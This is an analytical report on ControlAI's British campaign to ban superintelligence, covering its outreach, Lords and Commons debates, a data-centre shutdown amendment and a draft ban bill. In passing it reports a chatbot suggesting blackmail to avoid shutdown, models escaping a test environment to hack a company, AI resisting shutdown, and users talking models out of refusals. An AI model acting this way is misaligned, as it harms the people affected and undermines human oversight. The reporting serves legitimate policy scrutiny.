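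The estimate is weak. The study draws on ControlAI's impact report, its website and conversations with its staff, and does not explain how anyone linked a signature to an email. Even if staff know which MPs mentioned a constituent when they signed, an MP who heard from ten constituents and a trusted colleague might mention only the colleague, or might have signed even without hearing from either. The estimate also covers only direct effects. If an email persuaded an MP to accept a briefing, the MP's signature would count as a success for the briefing. ControlAI could test the emails' effect by comparing MPs who received many with similar MPs who received few.

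The number of emails is also small for a national campaign. If all 10,000 had gone to MPs, each would have received an average of about 15 over more than a year, while an MP's office commonly gets hundreds of emails a week. Few MPs can yet have felt real pressure from constituents about superintelligence. By comparison, Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign, which began in 2005, persuaded around 200,000 people to write to their MPs, or about 310 per constituency. Its early day motion, a formal statement of opinion to which MPs can add their names, was signed by 412 MPs, 64% of the Commons. The government announced a climate change bill 18 months after the campaign's launch. ControlAI could hardly have matched the Big Ask in a year and a half, because the Big Ask had a coalition of more than 100 organisations and a subject that voters already knew.

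ControlAI's larger totals mostly reflect its American work. *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) reports more than 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers from over 30,000 people between December 2024 and January 2026. That is about five messages per person, partly because an American can write to a representative and two senators. The 10,000 British emails are about 6% of the total, though a quarter of the mailing list is British.

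Some volunteers go beyond sending emails and train to carry out the Direct Institutional Plan themselves, through a programme run by Torchbearer Community, the group to which the study's two authors belong. The authors plan to examine how well these volunteers do, which would help show whether one-to-one briefings work no matter who gives them or depend on a few skilled full-time staff. If volunteers can give them well, ControlAI could reach far more lawmakers without hiring anyone.

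### Sponsored videos

British law bans political advertising on television and radio, including by groups that mainly campaign to change the law, so ControlAI almost certainly could not buy a television advert for a ban on superintelligence. The rule does not apply to YouTube. An April 2026 Washington Post report on influencers who warn about AI, also published by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), explains why ControlAI pays creators instead of relying on its own channel. The channel's videos from 2025 and 2026 had received just over 8,000 views in total, while one paid collaboration in 2025 received 1.6 million and an episode of the popular science series SciShow that ControlAI sponsored received 1.8 million.

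Miotti told the newspaper that there was a "massive awareness gap with the public" and that people now get much of their information from creators. According to his impact report, 14 videos were made in collaboration with creators who together have more than 20 million subscribers. That total doesn't measure how many people watched the videos. The collaborations were not necessarily paid, so the number of paid videos could be anywhere from two to 14.

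Little is public about the terms of the collaborations. The Washington Post describes the SciShow episode as a paid post but does not report the fees, the contract terms or how creators labelled the videos, so it is unclear whether ControlAI could approve a script or require a creator to promote its email tool. The videos had titles such as "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", which sounds like an appeal to act. Hank Green, SciShow's best-known presenter, evidently did not have to adopt ControlAI's beliefs. He told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he takes other views seriously and has interviewed people who hold them.

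The videos reach many people, but few of them write to a lawmaker. The two best-documented videos together had 3.4 million views. Even if all 30,000 people who used ControlAI's tools had come from those two videos, that would be fewer than one person per 100 views. British subscribers began sending many more emails in the second half of 2025, possibly because videos drew people to the site, but ControlAI has not published where its visitors came from. The videos have probably helped its campaign in Washington more than the one in Westminster, since three-quarters of its mailing list is American.

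### The charge that the concern is manufactured

According to Fortune (2025), David Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" of billionaires from the effective altruism movement. Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's adviser on AI when he made the argument in late 2025, cited the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has spent years mapping the organisations that warn about AI. A writer on the blog fromjason.xyz objects to Green's reliance on sources such as ControlAI and Anthropic, and sees talk of extinction as a way to end open-source AI and leave the technology to a few billionaires.

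The British polls are good evidence against Sacks's claim, at least for Britain. In October 2023, well before the sponsored videos, 60% supported a treaty to ban smarter-than-human AI. In January 2025, 60% supported outlawing its development. The questions differed, and the 2023 poll came after months of news about the extinction statement, but there is no sign that paid content created this majority. The Seismic Foundation's finding that people worried more about their jobs than about extinction also counts against him. If the campaigners were trying to make people afraid of extinction, they had limited success.

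The accusation about open source is partly right, because ControlAI's treaty would stop developers from releasing the most powerful models for anyone to run. But the treaty would also forbid the leading companies to build superintelligence, their stated goal, so it is hard to see the campaign as a service to them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the Washington Post that safety advocates do not raise the alarm to help AI companies. He worries instead that many advocates are too close to the companies to propose anything that would really hurt them.

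A better criticism is that payment and competition for views encourage exaggeration. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, described one about an experiment in which Anthropic's chatbot suggested it could resort to blackmail to avoid shutdown. The video flopped at first, but got 10 million views after he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in the company's paper. The Washington Post article does not connect ControlAI with that video, but creators who work with ControlAI compete for the same viewers. The Post also writes that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims that humanity is in imminent danger, though it cites no survey. Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI & Digital Policy, says money on both sides has polarised the field and drawn attention away from AI's effects on civil rights.

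Supporters of AI development pay influencers too. WIRED reported, in an article reproduced by the Tech Oversight Project (2026), that two parenting influencers praised American AI on Instagram for a campaign by Build American AI. They labelled the posts as advertisements but did not say who had paid. Viewers can discount a message more easily when they know who paid for it. By that standard, ControlAI has done better by speaking openly to a newspaper about paying creators. It could remove most remaining doubt by publishing a list of its paid videos, with the fees and the labels that viewers saw.

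### The open letter of October 2025

The best-known public call for a ban came from another organisation, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies. Its Statement on Superintelligence, published on 22 October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Several hundred prominent people signed at the start, and the total later passed 100,000. Signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, the former US national security adviser Susan Rice and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. The heads of the leading AI companies, who had signed the sentence about extinction in 2023, did not sign this statement.

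ControlAI wants the same thing, and the two groups are close. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, endorses ControlAI's campaign. He and Max Tegmark, FLI's president, also testified at the Canadian hearings that ControlAI says its work led to. But there is no good reason to credit ControlAI with the letter, because FLI organised it and Miotti does not mention it in his summary of ControlAI's results, which covers that month.

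The letter asks for much more than the statement that British lawmakers sign, since no law requiring tests could satisfy the letter. Because the letter also sets a condition of public support, opinion polls are part of the case for a ban. If 60% of British adults really do want to outlaw smarter-than-human AI, the companies building it lack that support in Britain.

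## Parliamentary debates and the emergency shutdown amendment

Signatures on ControlAI's statement have no effect in Parliament until a member asks a question, holds a debate or tries to change a bill. In January 2026, a month after the campaign passed 100 supporters, peers began to hold debates with ControlAI's help. They used a procedure called a question for short debate, in which one member puts a question to the government and others speak for a few minutes each. Peers do not vote at the end, but a minister has to reply on the record.

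### Two debates in the House of Lords

On 8 January, Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, led a debate in a Lords committee room. He began with a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about autonomous AI systems that may evade human control. He asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, to prevent its development in the UK, and to champion an international agreement prohibiting it. According to Hansard (2026), the official record, he thanked ControlAI for its support in preparing the speech. That support shows in his introduction of the 2023 statement on extinction, which used almost the same words as the first sentence of ControlAI's campaign statement.

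Eleven other peers spoke before the minister, some of whom raised different concerns. Baroness Kidron, who belongs to no party, worried that Britain depends on American suppliers whose systems it can neither inspect nor stop using. Baroness Bennett, a Green, doubted that large language models would ever reach human-level intelligence. Lord Goldsmith, who signed ControlAI's statement, asked whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms, as nuclear power plants do.

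Lord Leong, replying for the government, said that AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models and that the government was putting up to £15 million into research on keeping AI under control. He argued that most AI should be regulated "at the point of use", meaning by existing regulators in their own fields, such as medicine or finance. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, interrupted to ask whether this let the developers of general AI avoid regulation. Leong answered that the government was still working out at which level to regulate, and that he personally thought it would be hard to cover everything in a single AI bill. He did not agree to any of Fairfax's three requests.

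Three weeks later, on 29 January, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked in the main chamber what plans the government had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligence. He pointed out that states had agreed arms treaties during the Cold War. He also used an argument from Baroness Harding, a Conservative, that Britain had settled the moral question of research on human embryos before the technology arrived, and that other countries had learned from its answer. The Warnock committee proposed a 14-day limit on such research in the 1980s, when scientists could keep embryos alive for only two days.

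Hansard records ten peers speaking before the minister in Hunt's debate. Five supported a moratorium or a prohibition: Hunt, Clement-Jones, Lord Strasburger, the Bishop of Hereford and Baroness Foster, a former First Minister of Northern Ireland. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible while Donald Trump was president. The other four were sceptical. Lord Tarassenko, an Oxford engineering professor, had talked to colleagues at AISI and the Alan Turing Institute and concluded that a moratorium would be unenforceable. Lord Patel said that moratoriums do not work, and Lord Stevenson wanted the minister to confirm that the government had no plan to suppress superintelligence. Lord Markham, a Conservative, feared that a one-sided moratorium would let North Korea or al-Qaeda build superintelligence first, since it was easier to hide than a nuclear weapon.

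Hunt had asked for an international moratorium, so Markham was partly answering a different proposal. He was also wrong about terrorists, at least while a very large training run needs nearly a billion dollars' worth of chips.

Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister, did not mention a moratorium in her reply, although the question was about one. She described AISI's work and its role in a network of ten countries that study how to test AI, and said she could not speculate about legislation. She ended by arguing that being competitive in AI would keep Britain "safest of all". Her colleagues gave similar answers for months. Leong told Baroness Berger on 3 February, according to Hansard, that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on national security. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a minister telling the Lords in July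 that "we will legislate where we need to". Ministers discussed superintelligence as a serious possibility but did not change their policy.

ControlAI clearly helped bring the subject to the Lords. Hunt and Foster thanked it too, and Baroness Ritchie credited its briefings for her understanding that no technical solution was in sight. Some peers seem to have worked from the same notes. Goldsmith warned on 8 January against being left "scrambling for retroactive solutions", and Foster warned on 29 January against being caught "scrambling with retroactive fixes". She had been at the earlier debate and may have remembered his phrase.

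The debates also made the signatures sound like a stronger commitment than they are. Clement-Jones told the Lords that more than 100 parliamentarians backed ControlAI's campaign, then listed its proposals, including a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence and licences for advanced AI. Listeners could have concluded that 100 lawmakers supported those proposals, but the statement the lawmakers signed doesn't mention a ban or licences.

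### Ben Lake's debate in the Commons

MPs debated AI safety on 10 December 2025 in Westminster Hall, a second debating room where they cannot vote on the subject of a debate (Hansard, *AI Safety*, 2025). On 19 November 2026, Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP and one of ControlAI's signatories, led a debate on regulating advanced AI in the main chamber. According to Davies's *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (2026), it was the first debate there on that subject.

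Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, reported for the news site Nation.Cymru on 26 October that Lake would make much the same case in the Commons that evening. If he had done so in the chamber, the November debate could not have been the first. The site later gave only 19 November as the date of Lake's debate, so the two reports probably concern a single debate that the Commons postponed, as often happens to backbench debates when other business overruns.

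Lake wanted binding rules for the most powerful systems, limits on developing what he called runaway machine intelligence, and British leadership on an international agreement when the UK chairs the G20 in 2027. Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards* reports his argument that regulation had fallen behind the technology, but not the minister's reply.

The Prime Minister gave a fuller answer soon afterwards to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of Commons committees. Burnham said he would use the G20 presidency to seek an agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four "guardrails" that he wants countries to accept: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts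 should be able to check developers' work, and AI should stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it. This is close to what Lake had asked for internationally, but the guardrails are a proposal to other governments and would not by themselves bind any company in Britain.

### What the shutdown amendment would do

Unlike a debate, an amendment can change the law. While a bill is going through either House, members can propose to alter its text or add a new clause. The main problem for backbenchers who introduce their own bills is getting parliamentary time, which the government has already set aside for the bill being amended. But the Speaker chooses which amendments MPs debate in the bill's later stages in the Commons, and the government's majority can defeat any that ministers oppose. Backbenchers therefore often propose amendments mainly to make ministers respond.

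The Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled New Clause 12 (NC12) to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 18 March 2026. The bill updates the security rules for essential services such as energy and water, and extends them to data centres. In Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, says the government added data centres because of the cyber risks they face. According to lgonza and a co-author, Sobel drafted NC12 with ControlAI's input, and 11 Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs co-sponsored it. The co-sponsors included the Labour left-winger John McDonnell and the Conservative Sir Desmond Swayne.

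NC12 would let the Secretary of State order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an "AI security or operational emergency". The amendment defines this as a situation with a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security, or severe harm to human life on a large scale. The definition depends on the harm, not the system's intelligence, so ministers would not need the measure of general intelligence that ControlAI's own plan lacks. They could use the power against a fairly ordinary model that criminals were using to attack hospitals. They could also act before the damage was done, though how much evidence a "reasonable likelihood" requires is open to argument.

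Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes how the power would work. Data centre operators would install shutdown equipment and rehearse emergencies regularly. Ministers would have to give an operator as much notice as possible before ordering a shutdown, and the operator could challenge the decision in the High Court. After a shutdown, the data centre would have to reduce the risk and set up monitoring before it could reopen. The notice and the court challenge protect companies from a minister's mistake, but an automated attack could do most of its damage before a judge considered the case. In a fast emergency, ministers could give only minutes of notice, and the court could review the order only afterwards.

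The Secretary of State would also have to report on the causes and potential causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence as a threat to national security. This duty could matter more to ControlAI than the shutdown power, because ministers would have to publish an official assessment of the danger even if no emergency ever occurred. Such an assessment is close to the first thing Fairfax had asked for. NC12 would not prohibit superintelligence or require a licence to develop it. Markham had opposed a one-sided moratorium but supported kill switches in the same speech, so the amendment could attract people who reject ControlAI's main aim.

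It is less certain which data centres ministers could shut down. According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, a briefing on a site where law firms publish, the bill covers data centres whose computing equipment can draw at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company uses the building only for its own work. An H100 chip with its share of the server draws about 1.3 kilowatts. If the shutdown power followed the same limits, it would miss data centres with fewer than

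1,000 kW ÷ 1.3 kW ≈ 770 chips,

or about 7,700 in a company's own building. ControlAI's UK brief would require a licence from about 100 chips. Several hundred H100s can run many copies of a large model at once, so a company could run a dangerous one in a building that the bill does not cover.

### The amendment's path to the Lords

The Commons had not considered NC12 by early May 2026, when lgonza and their co-author published their study. The bill then moved to the Lords. In *UK gov floats new essential services measures*, Woollacott (2026) expected the committee stage there to begin in September. The bill evidently reached the Lords without a shutdown power, because Clement-Jones proposed one there.

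His version also lets ministers close premises or switch off systems as a last resort. According to Mondaq (2026), they could do so only if an AI system or data centre threatened catastrophe for people's lives, national security or essential services. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* quotes him calling it a "vital safety net" and a democratically accountable way to stop a runaway system.

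Amendments have a better chance in the Lords, where the government has no majority and nobody selects which amendments peers may debate. Peers usually withdraw an amendment at committee stage, after hearing the minister, and bring it back for a vote later. If Clement-Jones won that vote, the Commons could still remove his clause. The government publicly rejected the proposal in September, which is the last documented step. No vote or withdrawal has been reported.

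Ministers were meanwhile adding powers of their own to the same bill. In August they proposed new measures against risky technology suppliers, including a possible ban on buying from them. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that on 19 October they tabled an amendment to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) apparently describes the same clause and says it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world.

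Tarassenko, who had called a moratorium unenforceable in January, proposed three amendments on statutory powers for AISI, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. He had suggested in Hunt's debate that the law might require companies to let AISI test their models. That would largely meet the request in ControlAI's campaign statement.

### A dangerous model in two countries

The Cabinet Office told the BBC that Britain cannot "simply turn AI off", and that blocking access there would not stop people from developing or misusing AI elsewhere. To see how far this is true, suppose an American company runs 1,000 copies of a model, 300 in a data centre near London and 700 in Virginia. The copies start breaking into the computers that control Britain's electricity grid, and the company cannot or will not stop them.

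Under NC12, the Secretary of State could declare an emergency, because an attack on the grid threatens critical infrastructure. A shutdown order would stop the 300 copies near London, even if an American company owned the building, since the bill covers foreign operators that provide their service in the UK. The 700 copies in Virginia would continue the attack over the internet, and the company could start another 300 there if it had spare chips. The Cabinet Office is right that a British order could not end this attack.

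A fine or a ban from the British market might persuade the company to obey an order to switch off machines in Virginia, but not in the hours available. Only the American authorities could do that quickly. In a legal briefing on Britain's AI rules, Mondaq therefore argues that a kill switch needs international agreement on when and how to use it.

The order would achieve more if all 1,000 copies were near London, because it would stop every one of them unless someone had already copied the model elsewhere. If the company was still training the model across both sites, losing the British chips would interrupt the training until the company reorganised it. Miotti cited similar cases when he defended the amendment in a post on X quoted by Computer Weekly, mentioning attacks launched from British data centres and superintelligence under development on British soil. But few of the leading companies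 do their largest training runs in Britain, so the power would probably matter more against attacks than against superintelligence.

The government's argument therefore shows that a British switch would often be insufficient, but not that it would be useless. Ministers do not apply the same reasoning to their own clause, which would let them inspect AI companies abroad even though they cannot send police there. A company that wants British customers has a reason to comply with an inspection over several months. An emergency leaves less time, which is the best reason to have shutdown equipment ready in the data centres that ministers can reach.

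Better objections to the amendment are that hackers who gained control of the shutdown equipment could cause the very disruption it is meant to prevent, and that closing a whole building would cut off every other customer in it, perhaps including a hospital. Ministers would do better to target the AI system alone where they could. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, supported the power in ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* but thought Britain's reliance on foreign technology companies was the bigger weakness. Kidron made a similar point in January. If the grid's operators themselves used the American model, ministers would hesitate before switching it off.

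The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 already lets ministers make temporary emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, including through the loss of electricity or communications. They could probably use this power to close a data centre. NC12 would mainly add preparation, since engineers would install the equipment and practise using it in advance. The government could have offered a compromise that required operators to prepare for a shutdown without creating a new power to order one.

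Burnham's G20 proposal addresses the copies in Virginia, because he wants countries to agree that people can intervene when AI goes wrong. Other governments may ask what Britain has done to make intervention possible in its own data centres.

### The Joint Committee on Human Rights

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, had meanwhile spent months examining how to regulate AI. In September 2026 it published a report calling for a broad AI bill. According to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*, an independent regulator would enforce the law and require companies to be open about their systems. The law would cover the whole supply chain, from development to use. The committee rejected the government's view that existing regulators can deal with most AI at the point of use, and asked for the kind of single bill that Leong had thought would be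 hard to write. Ministers normally reply to such reports but do not have to accept them.

Within about six months, Sobel sponsored NC12, introduced the superintelligence bill and spoke for the committee, which he chaired when it published the report. Swayne, who co-sponsored NC12, was also a member. He attended when the committee questioned Narayan on 25 February, three weeks before Sobel tabled the amendment, according to the transcript in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Lord Alton chaired that session.

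These connections gave ControlAI sympathetic people on the committee, but they are not evidence that the group influenced the report. The committee's published evidence would show whether ControlAI made a submission. The reported recommendations also differ from ControlAI's position. They cover AI in general, whereas ControlAI concentrates on the few most powerful systems, and they do not include a ban on superintelligence.

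## The bill to ban superintelligence

On 8 September 2026, Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the Commons to stop anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in the UK. Neither the Lords debates nor the shutdown amendment would have made it illegal to build superintelligence. ControlAI had already drafted a full text, which a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, helped to write, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

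Sobel told MPs that no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control. In his speech, quoted by Pinsent Masons, he said it could improve itself, copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down, and called it "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". He also borrowed the slogan of the campaign to leave the EU, "take back control", and argued that a sovereign country could not allow such a threat on its soil.

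### The chances of a private member's bill

MPs and peers who are not ministers can introduce bills, called private members' bills. The Commons normally sets aside 13 Fridays in a session for them, and 20 MPs chosen by ballot get priority for that time. Sobel instead used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher speak for up to ten minutes in favour of a new law. An opponent may reply for up to ten minutes, and the House then decides whether the member can introduce the bill. MPs usually agree without a vote, since agreeing does not commit them to supporting the bill later.

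Private members' bills have occasionally made major changes to the law. One legalised abortion in 1967, but the government gave it extra time in Parliament. Pinsent Masons call it "very rare" for such a bill to become law, and those introduced under the Ten Minute Rule do worst. In most sessions, at most two of them succeed. According to Parallel Parliament, a website that tracks bills, often only the ballot bills get a chance to progress. Members know this and use the Ten Minute Rule mainly for publicity. Sobel wrote in PoliticsHome that his proposal would "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep".

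The next stage was the second reading, when MPs debate a bill's general principles. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) listed the bill for Friday 13 November, in twelfth place out of 28. A Friday sitting lasts five hours, so if MPs had divided the time equally among the first 12 bills, each would have had

300 minutes ÷ 12 = 25 minutes.

In practice the bills do not share the day, and the first on the list, about homes and planning, could have filled it by itself. At the end of the sitting the clerk reads out the titles of the remaining bills, and one MP can block any of them by shouting "Object". Parallel Parliament's *Friday 4th July 2025* (2025) shows MPs objecting to bills in quick succession without giving a reason. The House put some of these bills off for a week and one for five months.

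No news outlet appears to have reported a debate or vote on Sobel's bill on 13 November. Davies called Ben Lake's debate on 19 November the first of its kind in the Commons, and probably would not have done so if MPs had debated a ban on superintelligence six days earlier. Most probably somebody objected and Sobel named a later Friday. The bill would then still be waiting for its second reading, and he could keep naming new dates until the session ends, when any private member's bill that has not passed will lapse. Mondaq does not expect the next session before late 2027.

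Even a place at the top of the list would not guarantee a vote, because opponents can keep talking until time runs out. Supporters can stop them only if at least 100 MPs vote to end the debate. In May, ControlAI's list of signatories included 44 MPs, who alone could not have forced a decision even if they had all attended on a Friday instead of being in their constituencies.

### Sobel's bill and ControlAI's draft

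The bill's title in Parliament is the Artificial Superintelligence Bill. Law firms have called it the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which is the title of ControlAI's draft. The bill and the draft may not be the same document. A member needs only a title and a short summary to introduce a bill under the Ten Minute Rule, and often supplies the full text much later or never.

Reports agree that the bill Sobel introduced aims to ban superintelligence in the UK, monitor and restrict its precursors, and work towards an international prohibition. The definition, offences, penalties and choice of enforcer are in ControlAI's draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, and would become part of Sobel's bill only if he submitted that text, which he presumably intends to do. A version of the draft was online by May, and MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published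 by campaign group* (2026) dates its official release by ControlAI to 7 September. Press quotations from September differ slightly from the May wording, so ControlAI may have changed other details too.

The draft's main offence is intentionally developing superintelligence or helping someone else do so. A developer who is not aiming for superintelligence can still commit the offence through "reckless disregard", by ignoring a substantial risk that a reasonable person with the same expertise would have avoided. It is no defence that the work was meant to bring benefits, followed the industry's voluntary codes, or was a by-product of other research. Deploying or operating a superintelligence is a separate offence.

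To catch projects before they succeed, the draft also covers precursors, which it divides into resources, skills and accelerants.

A resource is a measurable input such as computing power. Companies that supply a large share of the country's computing power would have to record who uses it, how much they use and, as far as they know, for what. Every supplier, however small, would have to report any customer it suspected of breaking the law. But the draft contains no licences and no limit on computing power, so ControlAI's main legislative proposal for Britain no longer includes the thresholds in *A Narrow Path*. This makes the draft less vulnerable to better algorithms, which can achieve the same results with less computing power. It also makes large training runs harder to stop in advance, because developers would not need permission to start them.

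The skills are breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technologies such as biological weapons. They count only when an AI can exercise them "independently", with no meaningful human direction. The government would have to prescribe precautions that stop developers from materially improving these skills, for instance by filtering training data. Developers who neglected the precautions would face a fine, while those who deliberately trained a model to improve at a listed skill would commit the main offence, the same one as building superintelligence.

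This part of the draft would probably cause companies the most trouble. A model that is good at finding mistakes in software can help engineers fix them or attackers exploit them, so almost any improvement in programming also improves hacking. The draft covers this overlap by requiring developers to manage abilities that carry over into a listed skill, but it also requires the burden on developers to be proportionate. Ministers would have to decide how much progress in ordinary programming to give up, and the draft offers them little guidance.

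The word "material" is also a problem. An improvement is material if it meaningfully increases "the AI system's capacity", which seems to compare the system with its own earlier state rather than with models already on sale. On a literal reading, a start-up that trained a mediocre chatbot from scratch would have raised the chatbot's hacking skill from zero. The start-up would then be presumed to have run a substantial risk of developing superintelligence, although prosecutors would still have to show that it had behaved unreasonably. Comparing each new model with the best one already available would avoid this.

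The draft names only one accelerant, automated AI research, and bans it outright. This is research in which AI systems design, train or improve other AI systems, or the chips they run on, with "material autonomy". An AI has material autonomy if it shapes the aims or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage. Programmers could therefore keep using coding assistants, which makes this ban much easier to enforce than the one in *A Narrow Path*.

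The section on automated research may also be easy to evade. The draft's definition of the skills disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but this section has no such wording. A company could pay an engineer to approve hundreds of proposals a day without understanding them, then argue that a person had approved every stage. Adding the same three words to this section would close the gap.

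### The Home Secretary's powers and the penalties

ControlAI's earlier brief for the UK would have made AISI the regulator. The draft bill instead gives enforcement to the Home Secretary, who is responsible for the police and MI5. This fits the argument that superintelligence is a threat to security, but the Home Office has far less technical knowledge of AI than AISI. The Home Secretary could delegate enforcement to another public body, and AISI would be the obvious choice.

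Inspectors could enter business premises, copy records and make a company provide access to any of its AI systems. They could also forbid the company from watching or recording their tests, which would stop it from preparing its next model for the same questions. The Home Secretary could issue a direction to stop work if she or he reasonably believed that someone was likely to break the law in a way that risked contributing to superintelligence. An emergency direction could halt the work of a company that had broken no rule, if one of its systems was getting dangerously good at a listed skill. Each direction could last up to six months, and the Home Secretary would have to give Parliament reasons for renewing it.

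An individual who built, deployed or operated a superintelligence could go to prison for life. The same maximum applies to automated AI research. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, a formula familiar from the Online Safety Act. A court could add a daily fine of up to 5% of average daily turnover for as long as the offence continued. For a company with a turnover of £20 billion a year, this comes to

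10% × £20 billion = £2 billion, plus up to 5% × (£20 billion ÷ 365) ≈ £2.7 million a day.

The court would also have to confiscate the model, its training data and the hardware, and would normally have to destroy them. For a company that had spent billions on chips, this could cost more than the fine. Staff who reported an offence in good faith and had taken reasonable steps to prevent it would be immune from prosecution.

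The bill's text still needs work. The section that sets the fine for neglecting the precautions refers to the wrong subsection, so on a literal reading nobody would have to pay it. Government lawyers could correct such errors quickly, but they have no reason to for a bill that ministers oppose.

The offences cover only work done at least partly in the UK, so a company that did everything in California would not be covered. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, would be covered even if it trained its models in American data centres, because a "substantial part" of the technical or organisational steps would still happen in Britain. It could avoid the ban by moving its researchers abroad. Unless other countries passed similar laws, the ban would put more pressure on Britain's most important AI laboratory than on its foreign competitors.

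ControlAI's bill would require the government to seek a worldwide ban on superintelligence. The government would have to convene or co-convene a ministerial meeting on superintelligence at least twice a year and report to Parliament annually on its negotiations, setting out its objectives in the first report. A court could check whether ministers had held the meetings, but it would struggle to judge whether they had tried hard enough, and no law can oblige them to succeed. The government would also have to plan for a superintelligence appearing anywhere in the world and rehearse those plans every six months. The plans would be useful even if the ban failed.

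### Three tests of the definition

The draft defines superintelligence as any AI system that can seriously damage UK security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities", meaning the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition does not mention the system's intelligence.

The advantage of this definition is that a court could apply it without a measure of general intelligence, which does not exist. Generals and police chiefs could testify about whether they could stop a given system. But the definition covers some systems that would not usually be called superintelligent and leaves out some that would.

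Suppose a company trains a model that is exceptionally good at hacking and mediocre at everything else. Anyone can use it to disable the police's emergency communications and the army's networks for several days. This model would probably count as superintelligent under the draft, although nobody would normally call it that, because it can make the police and the army ineffective and so seriously damage national security. It does not matter that a person has to give the order, since the definition, unlike the list of skills, does not require the AI to act independently. A judge might read the definition more narrowly to avoid sending someone to prison for life for building a model that is only good at hacking, but the wording offers little support for that reading.

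The company could not defend itself by saying it had built the model to find weaknesses before criminals did. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, could not lawfully build it either, because the prohibition also binds the Crown. Supporters of the bill may welcome both results, but other members might want an exception for national defence, which the draft lacks.

Real incidents have so far fallen short of the draft's definition of superintelligence. According to Mondaq, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models showed the hacking skill that the draft would restrict, but they compromised a private company, not the army or the police, so the incident alone would not make them superintelligent under the draft.

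A research system that improves itself inside a sealed data centre is harder to classify. It might redesign its own training every week and be better than any human engineer, but have no connection to the outside world. Whether it "can" damage British security depends on whether a court takes the seal into account. If the court does, the system counts as a superintelligence only once it escapes, when the law can no longer help. If the court does not, the prosecution has to prove what the system could do outside, which nobody has observed.

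The definition cannot resolve this difficulty, but the draft's rule on precursors avoids it by banning automated research whether or not it is contained. The developer would be guilty unless a person had specified or approved each important stage. Containment would also be little defence against a charge of recklessness, because the court would have to disregard extra precautions, such as a sealed building, that only manage the dangers of a superintelligence instead of preventing one.

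The last test case is a system that surpasses people at almost everything and reliably does what its owner asks. The definition appears to cover it because it concerns a system's capabilities, not its aims, although Sobel's speech described superintelligence as a force nobody commands. If the system could outwit the intelligence services on its owner's orders, it could damage British security, and the owner might be a criminal, a foreign government or somebody who had stolen it. The developer's best defence would be that the system always refuses such orders and so "cannot" carry them out. To accept this, a court would have to treat refusal as inability, and users have often talked models out of refusing.

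The draft therefore forbids superintelligence even if someone works out how to control it. It has no end date and no procedure for lifting the ban once scientists agree that this is safe, whereas the Future of Life Institute's 2025 open letter asks for a prohibition only until then. Parliament could always repeal the law, but no clause in the draft reflects the condition set by Lord Goldsmith, who wants to wait until people know how to control the technology. One could defend a permanent ban by arguing that a perfectly obedient superintelligence would give its owner power over everyone else. Sobel makes a different argument, but he would need this one to justify this part of the definition.

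### The American bill

Two weeks after Sobel's speech, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar presented their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in Washington. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) dates the launch to 23 September. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) dates the bill's introduction to 3 September, probably by mistake, since Pinsent Masons were still expecting the bill after Sobel had spoken.

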